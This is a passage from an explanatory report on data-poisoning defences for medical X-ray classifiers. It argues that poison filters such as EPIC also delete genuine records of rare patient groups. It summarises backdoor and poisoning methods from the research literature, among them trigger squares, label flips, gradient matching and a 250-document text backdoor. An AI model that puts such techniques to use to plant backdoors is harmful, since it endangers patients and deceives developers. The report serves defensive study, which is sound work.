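If an old portable scanner leaves the same streak on 250 films, a filter that looks for isolated records may keep them because they resemble one another, but a method that looks for shared patterns may remove them. The spectral signatures method, for example, responds to any group that adds enough variation to its class, whether or not somebody planted it. If the 250 films lie as far from the rest as 250 poisoned records would, they will get similar scores. A hospital that ran both types of detector could lose both the isolated patients' records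 and the scanner's films.

### Tests on birds and faces

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to small genuine groups when a filter removes poisons. They used two common benchmarks for studying such groups. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds, most of them against a matching background, so a network tends to rely on the background. Only 1.2% of the images, fewer than 60, show water birds on land, and 3.8% show land birds on water. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, which the network must sort into blond and not blond. Blond men appear in 0.9% of the photographs.

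The researchers tried three attacks on Waterbirds:

- In the backdoor attack, they put a white square on images from a common group and gave them the wrong label. These poisons made up 1% of the training set.
- In the subpopulation attack, they added mislabelled images without a trigger, to lower accuracy on one chosen group. These made up 2%.
- In the gradient-matching attack, they used Geiping and colleagues' clean-label method to make the network misread five chosen pictures. The poisons again made up 1%.

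The CelebA experiment covered only the backdoor and used a random tenth of the images. The filter was EPIC, which deletes records whose gradients are unlike any others in their class.

As training went on, EPIC removed the poisons and the smallest genuine group at similar rates in all four tests, and it eventually removed most of both. It removed a much smaller share of the common groups. The share removed for land birds on water, the second-smallest group in Waterbirds, was in between.

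To see how much these deletions mattered, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared ordinary EPIC with two altered versions. One never deleted genuine images from small groups, and the other deleted them as early as possible. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst.

| Dataset and attack | Small groups spared | Ordinary EPIC | Small groups deleted early | Overall accuracy with ordinary EPIC |
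|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 50.7% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1% | 55.3% | 48.1% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 44.3% | 94.6% |
| CelebA (one tenth), backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 34.8% | 94.0% |

(All figures are averages of three runs.)

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower when EPIC was allowed to delete the small group, blond men, while overall accuracy stayed at about 94%. If blond men are as rare in the test images as in the training set, a 14.3-point loss on that group lowers overall accuracy by only 0.13 points. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would not notice a similar loss in a small patient group.

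Sparing the images from small groups hardly affected protection against the attacks. The backdoor worked on at most 0.3% of test images in every version. But the researchers could spare the small groups' images only because they already knew which ones were genuine.

The results are less clear-cut than the CelebA row suggests. On Waterbirds, the differences between ordinary EPIC and the sparing version were about as large as the variation between runs. On CelebA, the gap shrank as the researchers used more of the data, from 14.3 points with a tenth of the images to 9.2 with a fifth, 3.9 with half and 2.3 with all of them, which is well within the variation between runs. The number of blond men meanwhile rose from about 150 to about 1,500, which may have given each of them more neighbours with similar gradients. If so, the number of records in a group matters as well as its share. A group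 of 10,000 patients in the X-ray pool might keep most of its records, while a disease with 40 patients would not.

The table also compares EPIC with an improved version of itself and omits training without a filter. In a separate experiment with a subpopulation attack on the full CelebA dataset, networks trained without a defence had a worst-group accuracy of 41% to 47%. Ordinary EPIC scored 43.6% on the full dataset in the backdoor test, so it may have done little harm there compared with not filtering.

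The design of the poisons probably contributed to the overlap too. The backdoor poisons on Waterbirds were images of land birds on land, labelled as water birds, so they shared a label and a background with the smallest group. On CelebA they were images of people without blond hair, including dark-haired men, labelled "blond". For gradient matching, the researchers made the poisons from images in the smallest group. An attacker who imitated a common group might have produced less overlap.

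Defences for federated learning had a similar effect. In a simulation with 100 users, replacing the average of their updates with the median lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points but barely changed overall accuracy. Another defence, SparseFed, keeps only a small part of each combined update. When only one user in ten had any images from the small groups, SparseFed lowered worst-group accuracy by 55.1 points and overall accuracy by 12.3. That distribution of images resembles a network in which only a few hospitals treat children.

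### Boosting small groups also boosts poisons

Some training methods give more weight to records from small groups to help those groups. Datasets often do not record who belongs to which group, so these methods rely on guesses about membership. Just Train Twice first trains a simple model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as members of small groups, and repeats those examples many times in a second training run. GEORGE finds small clusters in a network's representations and gives them extra weight.

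Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that both methods selected the poisons along with the small groups. Just Train Twice picked out at least 98% of the poisons and about 95% of the smallest group, but no more than 10% of the common groups. On the full CelebA dataset, the backdoor then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the method from repeating poisons. On Waterbirds the figures were 20.4% and 0.5%. The effect on gradient matching was negligible, since the success rates of 20% and 13.3% differ by one picture out of 15.

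The extra weight could even harm the groups it was meant to help. Under the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with Just Train Twice was 61.6%, compared with 82.3% when the method gave the poisoned examples no extra weight.

The researchers tried combining the two approaches on Waterbirds. They used EPIC to list suspected poisons and told Just Train Twice not to repeat any image on the list. They varied the list's length by stopping EPIC at three different points. A short list left many poisons for Just Train Twice to repeat, but lengthening it added most of the smallest group. Bringing the attack's success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. The combination failed because EPIC could not produce an accurate enough list. With a perfect list, containing every poison and nothing else, worst-group accuracy stayed above 80% and fewer than 1%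 of attacks succeeded.

### A theorem about high-loss records

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a result about methods that select records by their loss. The task has two labels and one two-valued attribute, such as sex, which together define four groups. For each group g, let p_g be the average probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Let m be the group with the highest p_g. The attacker flips the labels of images from m.

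1. The probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, so the model gives the poisons' false label an average probability of 1 − p_m.
2. Assume that p_m is larger than 1 − p_g for every group g. In other words, the model is surer of the right label for its best group than of the wrong label for any group. This is reasonable if there are few poisons.
3. Rearranging gives 1 − p_m < p_g. On average, the model therefore gives the poisons' labels a lower probability than it gives the labels of any genuine group, including the smallest.

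The theorem turns this statement about averages into one about individual records. Let μ_c be the average probability for a genuine group and μ_p the average for the poisons. Assume that the probabilities have the same standard deviation σ in both groups and are independent. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

σ ≤ ½(μ_c − μ_p) × √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1),

then a randomly chosen genuine record has a lower loss than a randomly chosen poison with a probability above 1 − ε.

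Suppose the model gives the correct label an average probability of 0.95 in its best group and 0.40 in a small group. The poisons' average is then 0.05. For the ranking to hold at least 90% of the time, the formula requires a standard deviation of at most about 0.04, which is very small for probabilities between 0 and 1. The ranking may still hold with a wider spread, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

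When the conditions hold, a method that boosts every record above a certain loss cannot boost the small group without also boosting the poisons. The paper overstates this as an impossibility result for separating the two by loss. If poisons reliably have the highest losses, a filter that deletes only the highest-loss records could remove them and spare the small group. The theorem is therefore mildly encouraging for methods that delete high-loss records.

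In practice, the filter would still need the right cut-off and a very accurate ranking. With ε at 10%, up to a tenth of a genuine group could have a higher loss than a typical poison. In a group of 10,000 patients, that could be 1,000 records, four times the number of poisons in the X-ray pool.

The proof covers only poisons that are unaltered images with flipped labels, so it leaves out triggers and clean-label attacks. It does not apply to EPIC either, because EPIC compares gradients.

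### Backdoors that are already in the data

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues more generally that no detector can distinguish triggers from features of genuine data without making some assumption about the data or the attack. A trigger is a feature of some training examples that strongly affects a model's output, and genuine data contain such features too.

The paper gives two demonstrations with ImageNet. In the first, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Some genuine pictures also contain hats, so the poisoned ones were plausible members of the dataset. In the second, the researchers left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary network classify it as "tennis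 ball".

A chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, could act in the same way. It shows up clearly on X-rays, so a classifier trained to recognise collapsed lungs might learn to look for the tube. Anyone who added a picture of a tube to a healthy X-ray could then trigger the diagnosis. A detector that flagged the training images with drains would have found a real weakness in the model, but those images would be genuine.

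The paper groups existing defences by their assumptions and describes how each assumption can fail. Defences that rely on poisons having separate representations fail when attackers make the representations overlap. Those that rely on the trigger being small fail when it is the size of a hat. Some defences assume that training on poisons does not improve accuracy on clean data, which is false for certain clean-label poisons. Others assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in many examples. The paper describes this as unrealistic because many useful features appear in only a few examples. In medicine, the signs of a rare disease are one such case.

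The paper's own detector assumes the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, since a weak trigger would be of little use to an attacker. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples that have a given feature, after training on exactly k such examples. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the change from training on one more such example.

Rare genuine features can be strong as well. The paper's example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, because one more picture quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed. The same would be true of a rare disease with a distinctive appearance. If the X-ray pool contained no poisons, its strongest feature might well be such a disease, and the detector would flag the X-rays of patients who had it.

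A detector still works when its assumption is right, and a hospital may have other evidence, such as a record of who changed which files. But by this argument, no detector can identify poisons from the data alone in every case.

### Detectors that might spare small groups

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues believe that detectors designed on the assumption that poisons are easy to learn would avoid the problem. Such a detector flags the records that a network learns unusually quickly, and the record of a patient with an atypical pneumonia is unlikely to be one of them. But they think a realistic attacker can insert only a few poisons, which will be hard to learn, so the detector would miss them.

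That may depend on the trigger, since Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 230 poisoned examples among 2.3 million captioned photographs.

These detectors could flag other genuine records. Suppose a tuberculosis clinic prints its name in the corner of every X-ray, and almost all its patients have the disease. A network would quickly learn to associate the name with the tuberculosis label, just as it would learn a planted trigger. The detector might then flag all the clinic's records.

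Detectors such as ASSET and Confusion Training compare records with a verified set. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these detectors to delete records from small groups if the verified set mirrors the training data, because it would then contain few examples of those groups. They suggest that a set balanced by group might solve the problem, but they did not test either idea.

In the closest test, which used SAGE, Han and colleagues compared verified sets with and without balanced classes. Patient groups are harder to balance than classes because patients in the same group can have different labels. A hospital knows each patient's age and sex and can usually find out which scanner took the image, but it is less likely to have a database column for unusual anatomy. It could therefore balance its verified set for some groups but not others.

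### Evidence from medical data

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) provides the best clinical evidence, although its subject is privacy. It studies membership inference, an attack that uses a model's predictions to work out whether a particular patient's record was in its training data. The attack works best on records that noticeably change the model.

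For each of seven clinical datasets, they trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients. They then compared the predictions for each record from models that had trained on it with those from models that had not. Each record's score was

Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the models' confidence in the correct label after a standard rescaling, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 0.5, training on the record made no difference to the average confidence. A score near 1 means that the models predicted the record clearly better after training on it, which suggests that other patients' records had taught them little about it.

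Knolle and colleagues then found that small groups were often over-represented in the 1% of records with the highest scores. The last column of the table follows from their figures. If a group is 2.3 times as common in the top 1% as in the whole dataset, 2.3% of its records are in the top 1%.

| Dataset | Group | Frequency in the top 1%, relative to the whole dataset | Share of the group's records in the top 1% |
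|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department records | Patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | 2.3 times | 2.3% |
| Emergency department records | Black patients | 1.3 times | 1.3% |
| Emergency department records | Patients with cancer | 1.2 times | 1.2% |
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of cancer | 12.8 times | 12.8% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times | 8.6% |
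| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | 1.9 times | 1.9% |

A filter that deleted exactly these records would remove 1% of the mammograms but about 13% of those with suspicious findings. The mammogram models were trained only to estimate breast density, without any tumour labels, yet the suspicious images stood out.

It is unknown how closely the records flagged by a poison detector would match this list. Once a network has memorised an unusual record, its loss on that record is low, so a loss filter applied at the end of training might not flag it. A filter applied early in training, or one that used a model trained on other data, would be more likely to flag it. Group size is also only part of the explanation, since Knolle and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation between a group's size and its over-representation.

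*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) does connect this kind of distinctiveness with deletion, in one experiment on a filter that removes training records to protect privacy. The data were handwritten digits, coloured so that most even digits were one colour and most odd digits another. The filter removed more of the digits that had the less common colour for their group, and it lowered the model's accuracy on them. The paper calls this bias "in some sense definitional", because a model is more prone to memorise minority records and the filter is meant to limit memorisation.

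A classifier's known errors suggest whose records a loss filter would delete. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reports that models trained on three large public datasets more often classified ill patients as healthy if they were female, Black, Hispanic, young or insured through Medicaid. When a model classifies an X-ray that shows disease as healthy, the loss is high, so a loss filter might delete more of these patients' disease records. However, in one of the datasets, the most affected groups included men and people over 80, and the smallest combined groups, such as Black women, did not consistently fare worse.

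*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports similar gaps in a newer type of model. The rate at which a model classified ill patients as healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with a higher rate of this error tended to have fewer healthy patients classified as ill. A loss filter might therefore delete mainly ill patients' records from one group and mainly healthy patients' records from another, which would distort how common the disease appears to be in each. However, these errors were on test images, and losses on the training images could follow a different pattern.

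Filters for wrong labels would probably affect older patients most. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites research that found the highest rate of label errors in standard chest X-ray datasets among the oldest patients. Some of the flagged records would be mislabeled, even though nobody had tampered with them. When a condition is rare, it is harder to tell a mistaken label from an unusual but correct one, because rare examples have what *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes as "insufficient label information".

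In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues examined which records common error detectors flagged in five research datasets. Missing values were more frequent among historically disadvantaged groups. However, poor data quality in general was not associated with sex, race or age. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a filter will mostly remove disadvantaged patients' records. The patients at risk of removal may have little in common except that the dataset contains few people like them.

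These studies concern privacy, model errors and ordinary data cleaning. Research on poison filters has rarely examined whose records the filters delete. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) combined poison filtering with a measure of fairness on two general benchmarks. It compared how often the final model gave favourable predictions to men and women, or to old and young people, but did not report whose records the filter deleted.

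Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that average performance can hide errors in small groups, and they call for evaluation by subgroup. For a poison detector, that would mean reporting a false-positive rate for each patient group alongside the overall rate. Researchers could do this with CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two large public collections of chest X-rays that include patients' age, sex and self-reported race. They could plant poisons in the collections, run the detectors and count the genuine records deleted in each group. Testing how detectors treat records from patients with rare diseases would take more work, because the two collections label only 14 common chest conditions.

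## What is lost when a genuine record is deleted

A filter that deletes genuine records leaves a model with fewer examples to learn from. If it deletes some patients' records more often than others', it also makes certain conditions look rarer than they are. The model's risk estimates then no longer match the real risks, and its test results no longer apply to the patients whose records are missing. These losses are often too small to show in average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, even though the model can get much worse at recognising a rare disease.

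### A rare disease in a million records

In an invented example, 2,000 of the million pooled X-rays come from patients with a rare lung disease. A filter removes 5.4% of all records, the same as TraceGuard's average false-positive rate, but 40% of these patients' records. The 40% is an assumption, though not an extreme one, since EPIC eventually deleted most of the smallest group in the bird photographs. The table compares this filter with deleting the same number of records at random.

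| | Before deletion | After the filter | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000,000 | 946,000 | 946,000 |
| Cases of the disease | 2,000 | 1,200 | about 1,890 |
| Apparent prevalence | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.20% |
| Sampling error for the disease | 1 | 1.29 | 1.03 |

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from seeing only some of the patients with a disease. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so going from 2,000 cases to 1,200 increases it by about 29% (√(2,000/1,200) ≈ 1.29). This affects anything the developers estimate from these patients, such as how often the disease affects both lungs.

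The filter and random deletion each remove 54,000 records, but random deletion does almost no harm. The filter does damage because it deletes cases of this one disease at a much higher rate than other records. To replace the 800 lost cases, the hospitals would need about 400,000 new X-rays, or about 670,000 if they ran the same filter on the new ones.

### Why a single example can matter

A rare record can be more useful to a model than a common one. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why by treating each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, some of them very small. A classifier may do badly on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example, and some subpopulations will have only one example in the dataset.

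Such a lone record may come from a group so rare that the classifier will probably never be given a record from another member, so learning it has no real benefit. But if the group makes up roughly one in n of the population, learning the record is likely to improve accuracy on the whole group. Feldman's main point is that a single record isn't enough to tell these two cases apart. To come close to the best possible accuracy, a classifier therefore has to learn both kinds of record, including some that turn out to be useless.

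He puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone records the model gets wrong), where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is an average over the frequencies that subpopulations might have. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. Feldman considers 50,000 records and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only example of their subpopulation, and a model that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

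Deleting a record unlike any other in the dataset has the same effect as the model failing to learn it, unless the model can infer its label from the other records. The loss would probably be smaller for a classifier with only two labels, because it can often guess the label of an unfamiliar X-ray correctly.

Feldman also finds that when labels may be wrong, learning a lone record still helps if its label is more likely to be right than any other label, although the benefit shrinks as the label becomes less certain. Nearly every flagged record in the X-ray pool is genuine, which is a reason to keep lone records there. But this reasoning depends on a bad record harming only predictions for similar scans, and a backdoor can affect any patient whose scan contains the trigger.

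Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They defined memorisation as the difference that one training image makes to the network's answer on that same image:

P(correct label after training with the image) − P(correct label after training without it).

One study trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. It then compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it, which avoided retraining without each image in turn.

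About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though some were mislabelled or showed nothing recognisable.

Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of a correct answer on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of those test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs the two pictures looked alike, so deleting one unusual photograph could make the network noticeably worse at recognising another like it.

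A hospital would struggle to find out in advance which records have this effect. Feldman and Zhang tried a faster method on a smaller benchmark, retraining only the network's last layer, and it failed completely to identify the memorised images.

Later work broadly supports the theory. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites similar findings for text, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If that holds for X-rays, a film of a patient with mirrored organs could help a model interpret the film of a later patient who has both mirrored organs and an unusual infection. However, some rare records are worth little. *SoK*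 (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that a model may memorise a record that has no significant effect on any test case.

This evidence comes from photographs and text. Knolle and colleagues' results on mammograms fit the theory, but their experiment measured only each record's effect on predictions for that same record, not the loss to other patients with the same condition.

### Distorted prevalence and risk estimates

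A classifier that estimates risk learns from its training data how common a disease is. Doctors need its estimates to be calibrated, which means that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk really have the disease. Deleting cases more often than other records lowers every estimate. If the filter deletes cases without regard to how they look, the effect is

odds after filtering = real odds × (share of cases kept / share of other records kept).

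In the example, the filter keeps 60% of the cases and 94.7% of the other records, so it multiplies the odds by 0.63. A patient with a real risk of 50% gets an estimate of 39%, and one with a real risk of 10% gets 6.6%. If doctors order a CT scan whenever the estimate reaches 10%, patients now need a real risk of about 15% to get one.

Developers who know the real prevalence can correct for the deleted cases by dividing the odds by 0.63. But this works only if the filter was equally likely to delete any case, and most filters are more likely to delete unusual ones.

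Suppose 4,000 of the patients have a faint shadow on their X-rays and 20% of them (800) have the disease. A well-calibrated model gives these patients' disease labels a probability of only 20%, so a loss filter flags the 800 correct diagnoses as suspicious. If it deletes 640 of them and none of the 3,200 healthy patients' records, the disease rate among the remaining patients with a shadow falls to 4.8%, and a model trained on those records will learn that rate. The correction for overall prevalence raises it only to 7.3%, so these patients would still not get the CT scan, even though their real risk is 20%.

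The same distortion would mislead anyone who used the cleaned dataset for another purpose, such as estimating how many specialists a region needs.

### How a filtered test set hides the damage

Developers usually set aside some records to test the finished model. If they run these through the same filter as the training data, they remove the cases that would reveal the harm done by deleting genuine records.

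A test set of 100,000 X-rays with the same prevalence would contain 200 cases of the rare disease. The filter would keep 120 of them and delete the 80 that look most unusual. The figures below, also invented, show how many cases each of two models detects.

| Model's training data | Detected among the 120 | Detected among the 80 | Share of all 200 detected | Share detected in the filtered test set |
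|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 108 | 56 | 82% | 90% |
| Filtered records | 108 | 24 | 66% | 90% |

Filtering the training data made the model miss 32 more patients, but this loss doesn't show up in the filtered test set, where both models detect 90% of cases. If a hospital had measured a detection rate of 82% before adopting the filter and then filtered both the training and test sets, its measured rate would rise by eight points even though the actual rate had fallen by sixteen.

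The 90% applies only to patients whose X-rays the filter would have kept, but the hospital also sees patients whose X-rays it would have removed. Goh and colleagues recommend that hospitals test language models on cases that represent their own patients, such as written triage cases with the same mix of complaints the department sees. A filtered test set would not meet that standard for an X-ray classifier, because it would leave out some of the kinds of patients the hospital treats.

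An unfiltered test set may contain poisoned records. At a poison rate of 0.025%, 100,000 records would include about 25. If all 25 were healthy X-rays falsely labelled with the rare disease, they would make up 11% of its apparent cases and distort the result. But radiologists could check all 225 apparent cases by hand. The annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study caught about nine in ten false labels on everyday pictures. They usually missed clean-label poisons, but these would matter less here because a correct label does not distort the score in the same way.

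### When deleting a few per cent does little harm

In many experiments, removing part of a model's training data has hardly affected its performance. When Huang and colleagues deleted 10% of their captioned photographs, accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet or other image datasets. Feldman and Zhang found that removing a random third of ImageNet lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. They also found that memorisation matters much less for handwritten digits, which vary little and have many examples of each kind.

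Clinical data can behave the same way if the remaining records include many close equivalents of the deleted ones. A pool of 200,000 ordinary pneumonia cases would lose very little if a filter removed 10,000 of them at random. Deleting duplicates, blank films and files with the wrong patient's image should also do little harm, and Huang and colleagues attribute their result to similar junk in their web data.

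Average accuracy is a poor check, however, when the filter's deletions are concentrated in a small group. In the example above, the detection rate for the rare disease fell from 82% to 66%. Because only 0.2% of patients have the disease, this would lower overall accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points. The worst-group results on photographs showed the same pattern.

Dataset size also matters. Abtahi and colleagues write that small, specialised medical datasets contain 10,000 to 50,000 images. A dataset of 10,000 images with a disease prevalence of 0.2% would contain 20 cases, and the filter would leave 12.

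Developers can compare deletion rates across diagnoses before they retrain. A rate of 40% for one rare disease would stand out against an average of 5.4%. However, a dataset labelled only "pneumonia" and "no finding" doesn't record the rare disease, so somebody would have to look up the diagnoses in the patients' medical records.

### The legal duty to use representative data

In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will serve. Developers must manage how they clean the data, look for biases that could endanger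 health or cause discrimination, and identify gaps.

These duties conflict. A poisoned record should be removed because it is an error, but a filter that deletes 40% of the patients with a disease leaves the data less complete and less representative. Article 10 sets no numerical limit, and what it requires depends largely on the intended purpose, so a developer who sells a classifier only for adults does not need data on children. The article also lets developers meet the standard with several datasets combined, so a separate collection of rare cases might make up for some deletions. Because the article covers testing data, filtering the test set raises the same legal question as filtering the training set.

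Article 10 of the EU's AI Act does not yet bind makers of medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force in July 2026, amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules. The new date for AI in products covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that these products include medical devices.

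Their position could still change. The amending regulation lets the European Commission limit particular duties where product law already gives equal protection. The EU is also revising its medical device rules. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the revision in December. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act in the version backed by the Parliament's health committee could create new risks for patients.

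In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues non-binding guidance for AI devices. Abtahi and colleagues, who reviewed policy up to late 2025, say it covers a device's whole life. Manufacturers set out planned changes to a model in advance and keep monitoring its performance. Abtahi and colleagues criticise the guidance for focusing more on gradual decline in performance than on deliberate attacks, and they want the FDA to require tests for poisoning before approval. Monitoring could also reveal harm from a filter, but only if manufacturers report results for small groups of patients as well as the average.

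### Privacy limits on checking a flagged record

The best way to check whether a strange X-ray is genuine is often to compare it with other information, such as the patient's earlier scans, a later laboratory result, or films of other patients from the same machine. Privacy law makes some of these comparisons difficult, especially across hospitals.

Abtahi and colleagues describe the main legal obstacles. Under HIPAA, a US hospital can use patient data for its own operations or for research, but some uses may require approval from an ethics board, a data-use agreement or the removal of identifying details. They argue that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis that has legal or other significant effects on people. They add that a hospital may need evidence of an attack to justify comparing patients' records, but the comparison may be the only way to get that evidence.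 A search for suspicious patients could also conflict with anti-discrimination law.

Even so, the researchers call these "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", since both laws leave room for the documented security checks described earlier. They say their reading is not legal advice. It may overstate the consent problem for data sanitisation, because removing an X-ray from a training set does not directly change that patient's care. Their main example, a search for patients who had faked symptoms, could have much more serious consequences for the people it identified.

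The AI Act now lets developers of high-risk systems exceptionally use health data, ethnic origin and other sensitive information to detect and correct bias, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A developer could perhaps rely on this to check whether a filter deletes more records from one ethnic group than from another. But Article 4a does not mention searching for poisoned records, and the ban on access by other parties would make it hard for 50 hospitals to examine flagged records together.

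The European Commission has also proposed GDPR changes that would recognise AI development as a possible "legitimate interest", subject to safeguards and a balancing test, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that Parliament and the member states were still negotiating these proposals when the AI Act amendments came into force in July 2026.

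The European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health data among the EU's 27 member states, could also help. Abtahi and colleagues note that the European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the system's detailed rules, and they suggest extending its required bias checks to cover signs of poisoning. They also think national authorities could search for anomalies together without pooling their records. Until hospitals have a routine, lawful way to compare records, deleting a flagged X-ray will usually be easier than finding out whether it is genuine.

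## What to do with a flagged record other than delete it

Instead of deleting a flagged record, a hospital can hold it for review, check where it came from, give it less weight in training or correct it. It can also train the model in a way that limits the effect of a few poisoned records without identifying them. Most of these options should lose fewer genuine records than deletion, but researchers have tested few of them on clinical data, and a careful attacker could get around each one.

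### When deletion is worth the loss

Let q be the probability that a flagged record is poisoned, C_p the harm from leaving one poison in the training set, and C_g the harm from losing one genuine record. A simple rule is to delete the record if

q × C_p > (1 − q) × C_g.

Deletion makes sense only if C_p is more than (1 − q)/q times C_g. For a typical flagged record, that multiple is the number of genuine records flagged for each poisoned one found. In the worked example of a million X-rays, it was 219, so leaving a poisoned record in would have to do more than 219 times as much harm as losing a genuine one. The multiple would be much smaller for a more accurate detector and much larger if the data were probably clean.

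Both q and C_g vary from record to record. One X-ray out of 200,000 ordinary pneumonia cases adds almost nothing to the classifier, so a hospital can delete it on slight suspicion. An X-ray from one of 100 patients with mirrored organs may add much more, so the hospital should require stronger evidence before deleting it. Many detectors instead make rare records more likely to be flagged, because rarity raises a record's score.

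The rule is too simple because the harm from poisons is not proportional to their number. In Souly and colleagues' text experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. If X-rays behaved the same way, a cut-off that caught 160 of the 250 poisons would leave 90, probably too few for the attack to work. If this stricter cut-off had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the hospital would lose about 5,000 genuine records instead of 54,000 and get much the same protection. A cut-off that caught only 50 poisons might give no protection. It could even strengthen the backdoor, as in one of Hayase and colleagues' tests, where the filter deleted genuine images and left the poisons.

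It is therefore better to compare whole plans. Let a be the chance that somebody has attacked the data, s₀ and s₁ the chances that a planted backdoor works before and after the deletions, B the harm a working backdoor would do, and L the total harm from losing the flagged genuine records. The deletions are worthwhile if

a × (s₀ − s₁) × B > L.

If a is 1% and the deletions cut the backdoor's chance of working from 90% to 10%, B has to be more than 125 times L. A hospital has to guess most of these numbers, including how many poisoned X-rays it takes to plant a backdoor.

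### Quarantine and expert review

The hospital can quarantine flagged records, keeping them out of training until somebody has checked them and then returning the genuine ones. Assuming five minutes each, one radiologist would need about 4,500 hours to check 54,000 X-rays, or two and a half years of full-time work. That is about 18 hours for each poisoned record found, even if the radiologist recognised every one. Until the review is finished, quarantine has the same effect on the model as deletion.

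The hospital could start by reviewing the flagged records it would most regret losing, such as those with uncommon diagnoses. It could also review a random sample of flagged records to check whether the flags identify poisoned ones. If one flag in 220 is right, a sample of 660 has about a 95% chance of including a poisoned record and takes about 55 hours to check. Finding none would suggest either that nearly all the flags are mistakes or that the reviewers cannot recognize poisoned records.

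The second explanation is possible, since annotators missed most clean-label poisons in Zeng and colleagues' test on small photographs. Reviewers will also reject some genuine records. Abtahi and colleagues report that radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, even on expert panels. If reviewers rejected that share of the flagged genuine X-rays, they would discard between 1,600 and 2,700. This is far better than losing all 54,000, but still several times the number of poisons.

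None of the experiments described here measured how well radiologists recognise poisoned X-rays. An attacker who knew about the review could also submit thousands of odd but harmless images to use up the reviewers' time.

### A second detector

A hospital could delete or review only the records that two different detectors both flag. Suppose each detector has a recall of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and their errors are independent. Both would flag 242 poisoned records and about 2,900 genuine ones, or 12 genuine records per poisoned one, compared with 219 for a single detector. If the second detector can score records one at a time, it can be slow, because it needs to process only the 54,000 records that the first one flagged.

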